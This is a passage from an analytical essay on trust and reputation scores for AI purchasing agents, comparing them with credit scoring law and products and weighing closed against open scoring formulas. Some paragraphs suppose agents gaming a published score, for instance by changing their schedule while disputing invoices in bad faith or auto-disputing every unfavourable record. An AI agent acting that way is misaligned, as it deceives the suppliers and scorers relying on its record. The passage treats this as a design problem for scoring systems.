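Germany's highest civil court narrowed the practical effect in October 2026. According to Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, people can demand details of the calculation only if a company's decision about a contract depended decisively on the score. A person who wants to find a mistake before it leads to a refused contract may therefore have no right to the details. The court sent four cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only once it hurts"),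 criticises the rulings as a dangerous precedent.

### Companies have fewer rights

The purchasing agent's operator is a company, so almost none of this would help it. The FCRA protects "consumers", which it defines as individuals, and the GDPR protects natural persons. Germany's new scoring rule, which applies from November 2026, has the same limit, since the Bundestag text covers only probability values about a natural person.

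A company would have to fall back on general law. *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* arose from a 1976 report in which the credit agency told five subscribers that a building contractor was bankrupt. A teenager working for the agency had attributed the bankruptcy of one of the contractor's former employees to the contractor itself. Dun & Bradstreet sent a correction but refused to tell the contractor who had received the false report. The contractor sued for defamation and won $350,000, but had to fight the case up to the US Supreme Court, which upheld the award in 1985. Few operators would take a case that far over an agent's score of 64.

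A sole trader in the EU is better protected, and the owner of a personal assistant may be too, if the assistant's score can be traced to them. The owner of a shopping assistant could then have a right to an explanation, while a manufacturer that lost ninety days' credit would have none.

### Closed agent scores on the market

Ant International, a payments company, has released its Agentic Mobile Protocol as open source but has not published the formula for its Agent Trust Rating. The company writes that the rating "determines whether an agent is trustworthy and controls the level of autonomy". So developers can inspect how the protocol handles a payment, but not why one agent is allowed to spend more freely than another. The protocol includes a money-back guarantee for payment partners if an account is taken over. As described, this would cover losses when a thief hijacks an agent, but not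 when a genuine agent is wrongly rated as trustworthy.

DataDome protects websites from unwanted bots. Its *Agent Trust Score* describes a score from 0 to 100 that the company calculates separately for each customer. The score combines how securely the agent can prove its identity, what share of its activity looked legitimate, and how well known it is globally. DataDome does not give their weights. Only the second factor concerns conduct, and an honest agent could lose points on the third just for being little known.

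DataDome's score is specific to each customer, so the same agent might have 82 at one website and 60 at another. This means it isn't a portable reputation, although DataDome draws on activity across its whole network. The score has a fairly clear meaning, which is how likely the agent is to send legitimate traffic, so a customer could test it against its own fraud records. The agent's operator can't do the same, because DataDome shows the score to customers in a dashboard and its documentation mentions no way for an operator to see or contest it.

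Experian's *Trust is the foundation of agentic commerce* describes a service in which the bureau links each agent to a verified consumer and a device. Experian publishes no formula for the scores in its agent registry either. It promises businesses an auditable record that they can use in disputes and chargebacks, but these concern purchases, not the score.

Experian links the agent to a verified person, which is a good reason to treat the agent's score as data about its owner. The European rules on access and explanation would then apply. It is less clear whether the FCRA would apply, because that depends on what businesses use the information for.

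### AgentLair's three requirements

In an essay on why agent trust can't be proprietary, Pico argues that if only one company can calculate a score, a supplier that relies on it is trusting the company, not the agent. Lenders accept this arrangement with credit bureaus because building a rival score would cost too much, and regulators eventually gave consumers a right to dispute errors. Agents have no such regulator, so the company whose closed score spreads first could set the terms for everyone.

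The essay sets three requirements for an alternative:

- *Verifiable without the issuer.* A relying party should need only public material, including the keys and the method. Pico's test is whether it could still verify a score if the issuer disappeared tomorrow.
- *Open to refutation.* Events must be able to prove a score wrong, and somebody must pay when they do, through a penalty based on the Brier score or a forfeited stake.
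- *Backed by capital.* The agent or its operator must have its own money at risk. Pico doesn't accept insurance as a substitute, because the agent loses nothing when an insurer pays.

The criticism of closed scores is largely right, but AgentLair's product doesn't meet the first requirement. Pico writes that AgentLair runs all three "in production today". The main example for the first is a signed token that authenticates an agent's identity. According to AgentLair's product page, the token that carries a reputation to other organisations was still on a waiting list. Even with that token, the supplier could verify only the signature. If Experian signed its credit scores and published its public key, the scores would pass the same check but remain as closed as they are now.

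Pico calls the second requirement "falsifiable disputes", but it contains no procedure for disputes. A penalty for bad forecasts may make the scorer more careful on average, but it doesn't help an operator whose record contains somebody else's late payment. Credit bureaus at least have to accept complaints about such errors, though some handle them badly.

AgentLair contradicts itself on the third. The essay calls having money at risk "the only unfakeable signal", but the product page calls staking "capital-gameable", since a rich malicious agent looks the same as a rich honest one. The product page is right that a stake is not a reliable signal of character, so the supplier should treat it as security for the debt and keep it out of the behavioural score.

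### The case for keeping a score closed

The essay understates the case for closed scores. One argument for them is that people game a formula once they know it. Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik analysed this problem in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2022). The more a decision depends on a piece of data, the more effort people put into manipulating it, and the less informative it becomes.

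A simple version of their model shows how. Suppose that agents differ in true reliability and, to the same extent, in their talent for gaming. An agent's measured record is its reliability plus *w* times its talent, where *w* is the weight that the scorer puts on the record. If the scorer's squared error would be 1 without any data, then with the data it is:

(1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴

| Weight on the record | Error | How the scorer might arrive at it |
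|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | It takes the record at face value |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | It keeps adjusting the weight to suit the latest records |
| 0.59 | 0.29 | It commits in advance to a lower weight |

Taking the record at face value is no better than having no data. The best policy is to rely on the record somewhat less than seems justified after looking at it, because agents then have less reason to game it.

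This supports caution about weights more than it supports secrecy. The lower weight works only if agents know about it and believe the scorer will stick to it, which is a reason to publish it. Secrecy instead leaves agents unsure what to manipulate. A scorer might well want that, because a cheat who has read AgentLair's code can easily avoid its penalty for suspiciously uniform scores.

But secrecy is likely to protect agent scores less well than credit scores. A borrower has only one identity to experiment with, whereas an operator can run dozens of test agents, change one habit in each and see how the score changes. If the score is a weighted sum of thirteen signals, fourteen test agents could be enough to work out the weights, with one as a baseline and one for each signal. Even if the scorer hides the scores from operators, an operator can still see which of its agents a website blocks.

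A scorer may also have reasons for secrecy other than its official one. Basic Thinking (2022) reported that SCHUFA's official reason for hiding its formula was to prevent manipulation. But in a lecture described by Universität Hohenheim, SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, explained that publishing the algorithm would help competitors. Keeping the formula from competitors is commercially reasonable, but it doesn't make the score more accurate.

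SCHUFA has since changed its approach and in March 2026 introduced a score that consumers can calculate themselves, according to Fiedler (2026), in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*. The score ranges from 100 to 999 and is the sum of the points for twelve criteria. SCHUFA calls it the first completely transparent credit score in the world.

vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), from the federation of German consumer organisations, describes what some people did with this knowledge. They felt compelled to avoid switching banks, electricity suppliers or phone companies in case it cost them points. The federation drew on striking cases from its advice centres and warns that they don't show how common the problem is. Still, a person who stays with an expensive bank to protect a score looks more stable without being any likelier to repay a loan.

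The harm from publishing a scoring formula depends on what the score measures. If a purchasing agent games the score by paying on time, the supplier gets what it wants. But if the formula rewards regular working hours, the agent can change its schedule and go on disputing invoices in bad faith. A scorer that keeps its formula secret for fear of gaming may be measuring the wrong things.

Confidential records are a stronger argument for a closed system. Lenders send the bureaus credit limits, balances and payment histories that they would never put on a public ledger. The foundry might likewise tell a bureau, under contract, that a buyer paid £8,000 nine days late, but it would hesitate to tell every competitor. In the open registries of ERC-8004, by contrast, almost no rating comes with evidence of an interaction. The registries are much younger than credit reporting, so the gap may narrow,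 but a supplier deciding on credit today would be better off with the kind of data a bureau holds.

One accountable company can also correct an error in one place. Equifax's faulty code affected scores for 22 days, until one repair fixed the problem everywhere. If the foundry withdrew a mistaken complaint in an open log, every scorer with a copy would have to notice the withdrawal and decide how to treat it. A regulator can also order a bureau to change its procedures. The CFPB's order requires Equifax to identify furnishers that keep failing to investigate disputes, and it would help a scorer for agents to keep similar records on its reporters.

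This advantage depends on having somebody to hold the company to account. Automated complaints would also weaken it. If AI tools have already helped increase complaints about credit reports, operators could easily have their agents routinely dispute every unfavourable record. A small fee, refunded if the complaint succeeds, might discourage this without shutting out honest operators.

### Mixed arrangements

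Credit reporting suggests that closed scores can work with open systems, contrary to Pico's claim that the two "are not compatible". A scorer can open the formula, the records or the checking procedure without opening everything.

SCHUFA now publishes its scoring formula but keeps individual records private. If a purchasing agent were scored this way, its operator could see the agent's file, add up the points and find mistakes, while competitors saw nothing. The supplier could check the sum too if the operator shared the file. However, the operator would have no reason to report mistakes in its own favour. If the foundry's complaint were missing from the file, only the foundry or the scorer could point it out.

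Publishing a scoring formula also doesn't explain why it assigns the points it does. Blasek (2025), a law professor, asks in lecture slides whether SCHUFA's published points merely lead "from one black box to the next", since the points for each criterion rest on statistics that outsiders can't see. One man told a consumer advice centre that he had more than €300,000 in cash, no debts and a score of 695. He could presumably add up his points, but not find out why they were the right ones. To settle that, SCHUFA would have to publish how often people in each score band fail to pay.

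In a second arrangement, several scorers compete using the same private records. FICO and VantageScore already do this with the bureaus' files. If one scorer's formula is poor, lenders can switch to the other, and they can compare both scores with their own losses. Outsiders can sometimes test an individual criterion too. Lux and colleagues mention that the CFPB concluded from its own research that a medical bill on a credit report is a poor predictor of whether someone will repay a loan.

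Competition of this kind improves the formulas but not the records, so the record keeper needs a duty to correct errors and tell every scorer about the corrections. This arrangement seems to suit trade credit best, because the foundry's records stay private, the operator can dispute them in one place, and the supplier doesn't have to rely on one company's opinion. However, both sides must trust the record keeper, which will become harder to replace as its collection of records grows.

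The third arrangement keeps both the formula and the records closed, but lets an outside auditor inspect them and gives operators a right of dispute. The closed procedure in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling is a model for this, since it lets a court or regulator see the secret without publishing it. For agent scores, an auditor could recalculate a random sample. If 1% of the scores were wrong, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong score. The auditor could also check whether paying customers got extra points and whether low scores were followed by worse conduct.

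The supplier would have to trust the auditor, and the scorer would probably be paying the auditor's fee. The auditor could also miss a temporary fault. An auditor that checked only the scores from one random day at Equifax in 2022 would have had a 6% chance of choosing a day when the fault was live. To address this, the scorer could publish a hash of its records and scores every day. An auditor that came in December could then recalculate the scores from March, and the scorer couldn't repair them first without being detected.
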